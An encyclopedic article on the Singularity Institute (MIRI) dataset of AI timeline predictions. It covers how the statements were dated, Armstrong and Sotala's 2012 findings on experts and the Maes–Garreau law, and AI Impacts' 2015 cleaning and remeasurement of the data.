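# The Singularity Institute's dataset of AI timeline predictions and its reanalysis

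## How the predictions were collected and turned into dates

The Singularity Institute's dataset of AI predictions is a spreadsheet of 257 public statements about the future of artificial intelligence, made from the 1950s to the early 2010s. Ninety-five of them give, or can be read as giving, a date for human-level AI (a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's). Most later work on the dataset concerns these 95 timeline predictions. The institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, released the collection in 2012 and soon afterwards became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so later writers call the collection the MIRI dataset.

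People have been forecasting human-level AI for about as long as the field has existed. Alan Turing made something close to a forecast in 1950, and computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have since made predictions ranging from "soon" to "never". The dataset let researchers check whether the forecasts follow a pattern, such as whether experts name different years from everyone else, or whether all kinds of people tend to name a year about two decades away. The first answers came out in 2012. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned and remeasured the data in 2015, and in 2016 it found that the comparison of experts with non-experts had relied on a misread spreadsheet column.

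### Gathering the statements

According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers working for the institute, assembled the collection by systematically searching the literature. Kaj Sotala, also of the institute, then sorted the statements into categories, and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, assigned years to those that could be dated. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the spreadsheet, Armstrong thanks Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, and the institute itself for commissioning and paying for the data.

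The institute had a practical interest in the question because it had argued since its founding in 2000 that smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity's survival, and plans for such a threat depend a good deal on when one expects it. Armstrong and Sotala wanted to classify predictions about AI by kind and by the reasoning behind them, and then find out which sorts deserve trust.

Every entry is either a statement someone chose to make in public or a report of what several people said. These statements may differ from the answers the same people would have given in a poll.

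### Why 257 predictions give only 95 dates

Most of the predictions in the collection have no usable date because the compilers defined prediction broadly. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as "something that constrains our expectation of the future". The law of conservation of energy qualifies, since anyone who accepts it stops expecting a perpetual motion machine. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), states the same idea more precisely, counting every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. Under either definition, a philosopher who argues that computers can never think has made a prediction about AI without naming a year.

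Armstrong and Sotala divide predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions say when some milestone will arrive. Turing's forecast that a machine would pass his conversation test by 2000 is their example.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold. Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that a human-level AI that was easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment.
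- Plans say that a particular course of action would succeed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008 that a detailed scan of a human brain, run as a computer simulation, would amount to an AI.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles to AI, or the field as a whole. David Deutsch's claim of 2012 that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology belongs here.

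Only the first type reliably comes with a date, and even then the date may be for something other than human-level AI. Turing, for example, estimated a 30% pass rate in a test of conversation, which is a weaker claim than predicting a machine with general human abilities. Armstrong still plotted this forecast when he presented the data in his talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) at the institute's Singularity Summit. When an audience member asked whether he had filtered the predictions by what each author meant by AI, he said he had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI) because there was so little data. A stricter reading of what people were predicting would therefore have produced fewer than 95 predictions.

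A separate classification covers the route by which a predictor reached the conclusion. It has six methods.

| Method | What the prediction rests on | Example from Armstrong and Sotala |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Known causes that fix the outcome | A physicist working out a system's final state from its momentum, energy and charge |
| Non-causal model | A trend, extended without an account of what drives it | Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip |
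| Outside view | A group of similar cases that seem to follow one trend | Ray Kurzweil's argument that AI belongs with the many computing technologies that have improved exponentially |
| Philosophical argument | Reasoning about what machines could or could not do | J. R. Lucas's claim that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which asserts its own unprovability |
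| Expert authority | An expert's judgement, beyond what the stated argument supports | Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos", for which his expertise is the main evidence |
| Non-expert authority | The opinion of someone outside the field | Journalists, chief executives or historians talking about AI |

The 2014 paper renames the last two labels "expert judgement" and "non-expert judgement". The spreadsheet has two more labels, "restatement" and "unclear", which Grace (2016) lists with the original six in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

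Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that these categories are loose. Kurzweil appears twice in the table because his forecast combines an outside view, a causal model, Moore's law and his own standing. The labels describe the reasoning behind a prediction rather than the person who made it, so an AI researcher's extrapolation from computer speeds may be labelled a non-causal model. "Expert authority" is the label most easily mistaken for a description of the predictor, and the 2012 error came from that column.

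### From a sentence to a year

To compare the 95 statements Armstrong needed one number from each, and hardly any of the predictors had supplied one in a convenient form. Some gave ranges, some gave a year with a probability attached, and some wrote about machines well above or somewhat below the human level. He went through the list himself and gave every timeline prediction what he called a median estimate, a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. His procedure was as follows:

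1. If the statement gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
2. If it gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
3. If it reported the views of several experts, he took the prediction of the median expert.
4. If it gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he took that date as it stood.
5. If the wording was ambiguous, he read extracts from the source and made a judgement call.

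He also allowed himself to pick only a year the predictor had named or the midpoint of a range. This rule limited how much his own opinions about AI could affect the dates, but he still had to decide how to read vague sentences, which are common in this literature.

Three invented statements show how the procedure works. Suppose that three people make them in 2005.

The first person says that human-level AI will arrive "between 2020 and 2045". The midpoint is 2032.5, which rounds down to 2032, so the time to AI (the number of years from the prediction to the predicted date) is 27 years. This case is easy to convert, but the result is called a median when it is only the midpoint of the range. Someone who gives that range may well think the 2040s far likelier than the 2020s, and the midpoint doesn't reflect this.

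The second prediction is that AI will arrive "within thirty years". Armstrong gives this phrase as an example of a problem, because it could mean an end-date or a range. An end-date of 2035 gives a time to AI of 30 years, while a range from 2005 to 2035 has a midpoint of 2020, which gives a time to AI of 15 years.

The third says that "machines will be far more intelligent than any human by 2060". Under the fourth step the median estimate is 2060, 55 years away, but the speaker presumably expects human-level AI earlier. If she thinks superintelligence will take another ten years after that, her date for human-level AI is 2050 and the dataset's date is ten years too late. If she thinks it will take a few months, the error is negligible. Armstrong left such dates uncorrected because the list held roughly as many predictions of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI, and few of either. This should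 keep an average roughly right if the errors in the two directions are also of similar size, but a count of the predictions within a particular ten-year band is more easily distorted.

The second statement is the troubling one, because the 2012 paper relied on such a count to test whether people favour dates 15 to 25 years away. If "within N years" is read as an end-date, the prediction falls in that band when N is between 15 and 25. If it is read as a range and dated to its midpoint, it falls there when N is between 30 and 51. These values of N do not overlap, so using one reading consistently would put entirely different "within N years" predictions in the band than using the other consistently.

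AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* raises a similar worry about longer spans. A prediction that AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as one that it will come "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts later used two measures of its own, minPY and maxIY, which record when a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely, or less likely, than not.

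The third step reduces a survey of many experts to a single year in one row, so the survey counts for no more in the analysis than one author's passing remark.

### The public release

In his talk, Armstrong called the extraction of dates "a somewhat subjective process" and asked other people to redo it. He put two versions of the data online, one with his median estimates and one without, and told anyone who wanted to try to start from the second, because someone who had already seen his estimates would not be much of a check on them. He asked them to set their criteria in advance, or reuse his, and to publish their numbers whether or not they resembled his. The paper repeats the invitation in a footnote. Releasing the data also made the later corrections possible, since Grace found the misread column while looking in the public file for a division into experts and non-experts that was not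 there.

One of the rows is Armstrong's own prediction, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as a non-expert prediction in the analysis and added that he no longer stood by the date. The paper also cites a 2007 manuscript of his, along with a 1962 text by the mathematician I. J. Good, as an example of predictions based simply on the predictor's feelings. By the time of his talk, Armstrong gave an 80% probability that AI would arrive in something like 5 to 100 years, a range that ends nearly a century before 2207.

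### Two beliefs to test

Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to examine two popular explanations of why AI forecasts go wrong. Both assume that the dates reflect the forecaster's situation more than the state of the technology.

The older one is the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people date a hoped-for technology to just before the end of their own lives. It goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy, and found that the two matched for every person.

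Nobody can check that tally, because Maes reportedly neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, reports this and quotes Brooks's account in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the 2007 Technium post that gave the law its name. Kelly and a researcher therefore collected new predictions, this time of the "Singularity", the moment when a superhuman AI begins to change the world in ways people cannot now imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. Because that assumption is generous, the result supports the law only weakly. The law is also named after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had suggested that people place other technologies within their own lifespans too.

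Kelly's wording is also weaker than the version Armstrong and Sotala tested. His law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before the last date the predictor could live to see. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty and predicts AI in ten years satisfies it. Armstrong and Sotala's perfect example of the law is a predictor who expects AI at the exact end of their life, so by that standard the same prediction is forty years too early. Maes's tally, as Brooks describes it, fits Armstrong and Sotala's version better.

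The Maes-Garreau law may not apply to human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the supposed motive is a wish to avoid death. Uploading might let people do that fairly directly, but human-level AI would not obviously save anybody. However, the colleagues in Kelly's story believed that the first superhuman AI could soon be persuaded to invent uploading. For people who think this way, the arrival of advanced AI is almost the same event as being saved from death, so the motive would apply to AI too. The dataset includes such people and many others who had no such hopes.

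The second belief, the fixed-horizon claim, is that people predict AI will arrive in about the same number of years whenever they make the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala put this at 15 to 25 years. The usual explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work look relevant but far enough away that it is unlikely to embarrass them during their current career.

The two beliefs can be hard to tell apart from a single forecaster's prediction. Under both, a sixty-year-old who expects to live to eighty should predict AI in twenty years. At thirty, the same person should predict it in fifty years under the Maes–Garreau law but still in twenty under the fixed-horizon claim. Distinguishing the two therefore requires the predictors' ages as well as their predicted dates.

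## What Armstrong and Sotala concluded in 2012

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons independent of the data to distrust the 95 predicted dates. Psychologists had already listed the features of tasks that people learn to judge well, and predicting when AI will arrive lacks almost all of them.

### Why expertise should help so little

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau tried to reconcile two bodies of research that seemed to disagree. Decision researchers kept finding that experts make flawed and biased judgements, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts outdo novices at nearly everything. Shanteau thought both were right but incomplete, and that a lot depends on the task. Experts tend to judge well when they do the same thing repeatedly, can break the problem into parts, and get feedback soon, but badly when the task is unique and they never find out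 whether they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala put particular weight on feedback, citing 2009 work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Without feedback, expert performance drops sharply. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1995 that AI would come in 2030 has to wait 35 years, and then gets only one result to learn from. They found only one item on Shanteau's list that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that everyone expects them to make some mistakes.

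Forecasters can make their predictions more reliable by breaking the problem into parts, building a model and fitting it to data, or making interim predictions that can be checked sooner. Simple models built from an expert's own criteria often predict better than the expert. Kurzweil and Hanson had used some of these methods, but a surprising number of the predictors in the collection had not.

Disagreement among experts is a further reason for doubt. People listen to experts because training and experience are supposed to lead them to correct views. If experts with the same training reach opposite views, their training can't be what produced those views. Outsiders can dismiss one eccentric, but they have little skill at choosing between two large camps. A good track record would help them choose, but hardly any AI forecaster had one.

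All of this applies to non-experts too, except that there was never a reason to trust their judgement. Armstrong and Sotala recommend reading a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it, or at least asking whether it would seem as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

These arguments suggest that the dates will be unreliable, but they don't tell anyone whether the dates are too early or too late.

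### Steady work and new ideas

Some predictors thought AI would come from a lot of hard work and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind". Others thought it would take unexpected new ideas, or "insight". People are fairly good at predicting grind. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they aren't working on it themselves, and even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, usually come out close to their announced dates. Moore's law is the extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers average out to steady exponential growth.

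Insight is much harder to date, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They thought AI might be harder to date than a proof of it, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas nobody could say which insights AI required.

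Many predictors argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, and then used Moore's law to find the year. Moore's law may well give the right year for the hardware, but it can't show that hardware is all that is missing, and many of the predictors never argued that it was. Armstrong and Sotala thought that advocates of brain emulation were among the few who argued convincingly that grind would be enough.

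### What the dates looked like

Armstrong then plotted his median estimates against the years in which people made the predictions. Gaps of fifty years between experts' predicted dates were common. If two people name years that are fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives, so a spread this wide limits how accurate the group can be. However, the plot pools six decades of forecasts, and some of the gap between a prediction made in the 1960s and one made in the 2000s may come from what people learned in between.

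The paper's best-known result compares experts with non-experts. Grace found in 2016 that this split was wrong, so the figures below do not really compare those two groups. As published, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala considered the expert figure alone weak evidence that experts favour such dates. They were more troubled that the two groups' graphs looked almost identical, which suggested that experts and non-experts were choosing their dates through similar psychological processes. They conceded that the experts could still be more accurate.

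Armstrong had published most of these results in *AI timeline predictions* (2012), posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 August, a few months before the paper. The post gives more detail about the distribution. Twelve of the 95 predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Of the rest, 40% were for 15 to 25 years ahead and half were for 15 to 30 years ahead. An even spread over the 75 years would have put about 13% in a ten-year band, so the bunching is considerable. But nobody had a reason to expect an even spread, and many people honestly guessing "a few decades" would also produce a cluster around that range.

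Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, as their dates had passed without human-level AI. Most were from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. The failed predictions and the rest had a similar spread in how many years away they placed AI, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters might well be making the same mistakes as their predecessors. The comparison is flawed because only predictions short enough to come due by 2012 could have failed.

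Armstrong had noticed that the failed group contained no very long forecasts, but he had another explanation. The collection contains no predictions of more than fifty years made before the 1990s. He suspected that this gap was partly an artefact, because early sceptics tended to declare AI impossible, which gives no date to plot, while later sceptics were more inclined to say "in a century or two". If so, the apparent growth in very long forecasts may reflect a change in how sceptics expressed themselves more than a change in what people believed.

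### Do people predict AI for the end of their lives?

To test the Maes–Garreau law, Sotala estimated the year in which each predictor could expect to die and subtracted it from the predicted date of AI. A result of zero means that AI is predicted to arrive in the year of the predictor's expected death, −20 means 20 years before it, and +20 means 20 years after it.

He explained his method in the discussion under the August post. He assumed that everyone lives to 80, and that anyone who made a prediction after 80 would die at the age they were when they made it. He called this "somewhat ugly", but the alternative was to look up actuarial tables for every age and year. He kept only each person's earliest prediction, because otherwise a few prolific people would have dominated the small sample.

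This left 37 predictions, of which six (16%) fell within five years of zero in either direction. In the paper's larger sample, 12 of 55 (22%) fell in the same range. Armstrong and Sotala took both results as evidence against the law. Neither text gives the share that chance alone would produce, so the two percentages are hard to interpret. When a reader asked what would happen if ages and predictions were paired at random, the reply was only that the results looked roughly like that.

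Sotala's list of all 37 values, however, gives a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Six values lie between −5 and +5, compared with seven in the equally wide range from −16 to −6 and four in the range from +6 to +16, so the values don't cluster around zero. The median is +2, but the values run from −41 to +184, and a median near zero could easily arise without the law, because a typical middle-aged predictor has about thirty years left to live and a typical forecast is a few decades long.

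An earlier count by Sotala also did not support Kelly's looser version of the law, which says that most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. Of the 65 predictions he could check, 31 dated AI before the predictor's expected death. With one prediction per person, the count was 19 of 46. These samples include predictors who did not look forward to AI, so they don't test Kelly's exact claim about favourable predictions.

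AI Impacts later calculated the correlation between predictors' ages and their predicted time to AI, which avoids having to choose a window around zero. The Maes–Garreau law implies a strong negative correlation. In the MIRI dataset the correlation is −0.017, or practically zero, which fits the fixed-horizon claim better.

### The call for more uncertainty, and what readers objected to

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone using an AI timeline prediction should be much more uncertain about it. Their theory had suggested that experts would predict badly, and the data seemed to support this. The experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of amateurs or of people already proved wrong.

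In August, Armstrong had accepted that modern experts might be right this time, perhaps because they had better information. But he thought it extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed, unbiased people would produce the same distribution of dates as their biased and mistaken predecessors. This is the weakest part of the inference, because two groups can resemble each other in a small sample for many reasons.

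Several readers of *AI timeline predictions* raised the problem of the small sample. One stretched Armstrong's chart in Microsoft Paint, drew diagonal lines across it, and found four or five clusters of people who seemed to agree on a calendar date, such as 2000 or the 2020s and 2030s. This pattern would be an alternative to the fixed-horizon claim, since people who share a target year should predict fewer years as it approaches. Another reader replied that clusters found in so little data were unlikely to hold up. A third was more than 95% confident that a formal analysis would find no difference between the expert and amateur distributions, and thought Armstrong could have made his case more strongly.

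Armstrong replied that he had deliberately run no formal statistics because, with so little data and so many possible biases, they would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty". That would be a fair reason to distrust a significant result. But the paper's main finding was that two groups did not differ, and a simple calculation would have made readers less certain of it. With groups of 62 and 33, the shares in the 16-to-25-year band would have had to differ by about twenty percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Quite a large difference between experts and everyone else could therefore have gone undetected.

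A separate objection was that the predictors had selected themselves. People who think AI is close have more reason to talk about it in public, so published forecasts may be earlier than those of the field as a whole. The reader who raised this suggested separating published statements from surveys, in which someone else chooses whom to ask. That was difficult because the dataset gives each survey only one row. Another participant proposed splitting surveys into individual answers where the sources allowed it, and was told that the whole process was "very open to improvements". AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* later described the same bias and added that optimists are also more likely to become AI experts.

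Someone else wondered whether the amateurs' predictions matched the experts' because the amateurs had copied them. Armstrong thought they hadn't, because copying should have given both groups the same calendar dates, and he saw no reason for it to produce the same distribution of times to AI. The amateurs he had read mostly just asserted a date, sometimes mentioning Moore's law. A commenter on the November post announcing Armstrong and Sotala's paper likewise reported that predictors very rarely cited each other and that many of the dates looked like individual guesses.

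The longest argument was about what to do after losing trust in the experts. One reader said he would treat all the predictions as noise. Another warned him that people who say this usually start relying on their own prediction without noticing. The first reader replied that he knew even less than the experts, so he would base no decisions on arguments about advanced AI. Failing that, he would look at how other long-standing predictions had turned out, and the obvious examples to him were the Second Coming and the flying car. His critic asked why he compared AI to the Rapture rather than to space travel or neuroscience, and suspected he had picked the comparison to fit an answer he already had. A third participant pointed out that ignoring every argument about AI is itself a decision about AI.

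The critic advised widening the range of plausible dates in both directions, and the same advice follows from Armstrong and Sotala's paper. The paper does not show that AI must be a long way off, because unreliable forecasts can be too late as well as too early.

### The 2014 journal paper

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh submitted their follow-up paper to a journal in March 2013, and it appeared online in April 2014. For the timeline predictions, they mostly summarise the 2012 work. They keep the classification of predictions, Shanteau's list and the contrast between grind and insight, and they repeat the findings about experts, failed predictions, the Maes–Garreau law and the 15-to-25-year peak, without correcting the expert split.

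Armstrong and Sotala also report that the standard deviation of the predicted dates, excluding those beyond 2100, was 26 years for the experts and 27 for the non-experts. They write that the predictions seem little better than random guesses, and that timeline predictions in general contain "little useful information". These are strong claims, given that accuracy could not be measured directly because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. In a footnote, they acknowledge that self-selection may be a problem, citing a single data point, based on a 1973 article by the AI researcher Donald Michie, which suggests that experts who publish predictions differ from the mainstream of their fields.

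Most of the paper is new and consists of five case studies of famous predictions. One of them measures Kurzweil's track record, which was not possible with the 95 dates. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements he had made in 1999 about the year 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had credited himself with 127 out of 147 in one count and 102 out of 108 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he made poor use of feedback, and that his model of exponential trends deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

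Two other cases contrast experts with an outsider. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, knew as much about computers as anyone and badly underestimated the work ahead. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, correctly predicted in 1965 that its optimism would fade. When Armstrong posted a preprint, a reader objected that Armstrong and colleagues had studied Dreyfus only because he turned out to be partly right, and that choosing cases this way would favour mistaken experts and successful laymen. The reply was that the Dartmouth conference is also famous and was very wrong. But this example fits the reader's objection, since the Dartmouth organisers were mistaken experts.

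## How AI Impacts cleaned and remeasured the data in 2015

AI Impacts (2015) published its own version of the dataset on 20 May, which had 65 predictions instead of Armstrong and Sotala's 95. It also discarded Armstrong's median estimates and reread every statement, using two measures of its own.

### Which rows it removed

AI Impacts took out five kinds of entry:

- summaries of large surveys, because a survey median and one person's public statement seemed too different to treat alike
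- duplicates, where two sources gave the same data
- repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart
- entries that someone appeared to have collected in a biased way, if it could not correct the bias
- statements that did not seem to be about general AI.

AI Impacts also added some predictions that the original compilers had missed, so it must have removed more than thirty. The deleted rows are still on the last sheet of the spreadsheet, most with an explanation.

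The ten-year rule is a compromise between counting every prediction and counting only one per person. If a futurist repeats one date in five interviews, counting it five times would make the field look more united than it is. But someone who returns to the question after fifteen years may have learned something in between.

The 65 predictions left after AI Impacts removed statements about other kinds of AI still referred to different events. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) lists some of the things people mean by human-level AI, from a near-perfect replica of a person to software that can undercut a human worker without resembling one. Two researchers who answered the same interviewer had very different meanings in mind. AI Impacts reports that Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine processes information on roughly the same principles as people do,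 even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do around 80% of human jobs, which could happen decades before or after what Wang described.

### The missing half of a bet

The biased entries came mostly from recording only one side of a disagreement. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, three humans and a computer. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins otherwise.

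Kurzweil and Kapor made definite claims about the same date in their bet, which is still open. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that the original collection includes Kurzweil's claim as a prediction but leaves out Kapor's. Kapor's claim is a reverse prediction, a statement that human-level AI will not exist by a given date.

Recording only predictions that AI will arrive can also fill a dataset with dates that no forecaster chose. Suppose someone asks ten people whether AI will exist by 2050, and five say yes. A compiler with this habit would record five predictions of 2050 and nothing else. If the question had been about 2080, the same ten people would have supplied several predictions of 2080. The original data contained several estimates of exactly 70 years for a similar reason. They came from a group who had apparently been asked to choose between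 "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and only the first answer was recorded as a prediction.

A careful compiler can avoid this error when both answers are on record, but often the second answer doesn't exist. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it in their books, but the others have no reason to, so even a careful compiler can't find out what they think.

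### Two measures in place of one

Armstrong had reduced each statement to one year. AI Impacts instead recorded up to two:

- **minPY**, the minimum probable year, is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not.
- **maxIY**, the maximum improbable year, is the latest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not.

The statement "AI will arrive in about 2045" has a maxIY and a minPY of 2045, because it implies that AI is unlikely before that year and likely after it. The statement "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" has a maxIY of 2050 but no minPY, because it gives no year by which AI is likely. Kapor's side of the bet can therefore go into the data, with a maxIY of 2029.

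Both numbers describe what a person said, which may be quite different from what they believe. Someone who thinks AI is likely by 2020, and who agrees when asked that it will exist in 2060, gets a minPY of 2060. A more extreme example is the statement "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD", which has a minPY of 3000 although the speaker clearly expects AI much sooner. If a statement is sincere, the year by which the person would give AI even odds of existing can't be later than their minPY or earlier than their maxIY.

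| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's median estimate, original data | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's median estimate, cleaned data | 2030 | 2046 |
| minPY, cleaned data | 2037 | 2067 |
| maxIY, cleaned data | 2033 | 2067 |

Cleaning the data did not change the median under Armstrong's rule. Interpreting the statements differently moved it by three to seven years, which is small compared with the differences between forecasters. If every forecaster had given both numbers, the median year by which they actually thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving would lie between 2033 and 2037. Many statements give only one, so the two medians describe somewhat different groups of people, and the true median could fall outside that range.

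The means are nearly useless. The mean minPY of 2067 is thirty years later than the median, mainly because a few people named dates in the very distant future. One prediction, made in 2012, was for the year 3012. In a list of 65, changing a single entry from 2037 to 3012 raises the mean by 15 years and barely affects the median.

AI Impacts did not rerun Armstrong and Sotala's own comparisons on the cleaned data. Armstrong and Sotala made most of those comparisons by eye, such as judging whether two graphs showed a "visible difference", and someone else might have judged even the original data differently.

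### Who expects AI soonest

AI Impacts also sorted the predictors by occupation into AGI researchers (people trying to build general intelligence), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. According to *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015), a colleague did the sorting quickly, using his knowledge of the field and some web searches. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already.

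| Group, statements since 2000 | Number | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and AI researchers is the most informative of these differences because those two groups are the largest. About 85% of the AGI researchers (11 of 13) named an earlier date than the median AI researcher. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

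Some of the gap could come from timing, since AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier. Timing has a large effect over longer periods. The seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 have a median of 1988, largely because several of them were writing decades before anyone else in the data. But the later predictions span only about a dozen years, which is too short to easily explain the whole 18-year gap.

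The median for "others" is very unreliable. AI Impacts gives it as 2101 in one table and 2062 in another, without explaining the difference. The group has only six people, so moving one of them to another category could easily shift the median by decades.

Grace considers three explanations for the AGI researchers' early dates. They may know more, because they work closest to the problem. They may be committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Or they may have joined the subfield because they already thought AGI was near. She finds it hard to imagine that this selection effect plays no part. If expertise explains the early dates, people should listen to AGI researchers more than to anyone else, but under the other two explanations they should listen less.

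She tried to tell the explanations apart by the shapes of the curves. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted waiting time by the same fraction, such as half. Selection should make the AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of AI researchers in general. Expertise might narrow the range of predicted dates. With so few people, all three would produce similar graphs, and all three roughly fit the data.

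AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that if selection is responsible, most of the error is in the smaller group's predictions. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI researchers work on AGI, and that on average they predict AI will arrive 18 years earlier than the other 90 do. If the average for all 100 is correct, the AGI researchers' average is about 16 years too early and the others' is about 2 years too late.

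Optimists in one subfield distort the overall median only if they make more than their share of the predictions. AGI researchers probably did, since they are a small part of AI but made 13 of the dataset's 41 statements since 2000.

### Public statements and surveys

To estimate how much self-selection affects public predictions, AI Impacts compared seven survey results with the median minPY of similar people in the dataset. The participant descriptions below come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015).

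| Survey | Who answered | Similar people's statements | Survey median | Survey compared with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI researchers, in interviews | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI researchers, in interviews | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| FHI, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on AGI and its impacts | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
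| Klein, 2007 | 888 people, perhaps mostly futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| AI@50, 2006 | People at an AI conference | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within the range |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

AI Impacts concluded that about half the surveys gave later dates than expected and the rest were about as expected. It estimated the difference at roughly a decade, though elsewhere it says less than a decade.

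The evidence for even that is thin. The ranges for the FHI and Klein surveys span about thirty years and would contain most of the other surveys' medians too, so those two comparisons were unlikely to show a difference. The largest gap, Bainbridge's, depends on which median one uses for the six "others". With 2101 instead of 2062, the survey is 16 years earlier than the statements. The Kruel interviews are in both sets of data. But the true gap may be larger than in the table, because a minPY can be much later than the year a person has in mind, while several of the surveys asked for that year directly. This makes the public statements look later than they should.

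Armstrong and Sotala had also found that a survey gave later dates than public statements. AI Impacts objected that the survey was from the early 1970s and most of the statements were from recent decades, so the difference could have come from when the predictions were made rather than how they were collected.

There are better reasons than these numbers to expect public statements to be biased toward early dates. Authors like to say something surprising, which favours both very early and very late dates. People who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it, as one of Armstrong's readers had pointed out in 2012, and publishers are probably keener to print them. Reverse predictions go unrecorded. All of this should affect surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and respondents are usually anonymous, so they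 have less to gain from a striking answer. But surveys don't correct for optimists being more likely to become AI researchers.

### Age and the Maes–Garreau law

Wishful thinking may also produce early dates, and researchers can check one version of it, the Maes–Garreau law. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for the year of their death, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted time to AI by one year, and the correlation between the two would be −1. Real people would follow such a law only loosely, but the correlation in the dataset was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts concluded that the law is either very weak for human-level AI or hidden by some other effect.

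Extreme predictions distort correlations as well as means, so they could be hiding the relationship the law predicts. If sixty people obeyed the law perfectly, adding one person of average age who predicts AI in a thousand years would weaken the correlation from −1 to about −0.1. A result near zero is therefore much weaker evidence against the law if the calculation included the prediction for 3012. Sotala's earlier count of how many predictions fell close to the predictor's expected death doesn't have this problem, because a forecast 900 years too late counts as only one miss. That count also found no clustering, and the two results together make a stronger case against the law.

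### Old predictions and new ones

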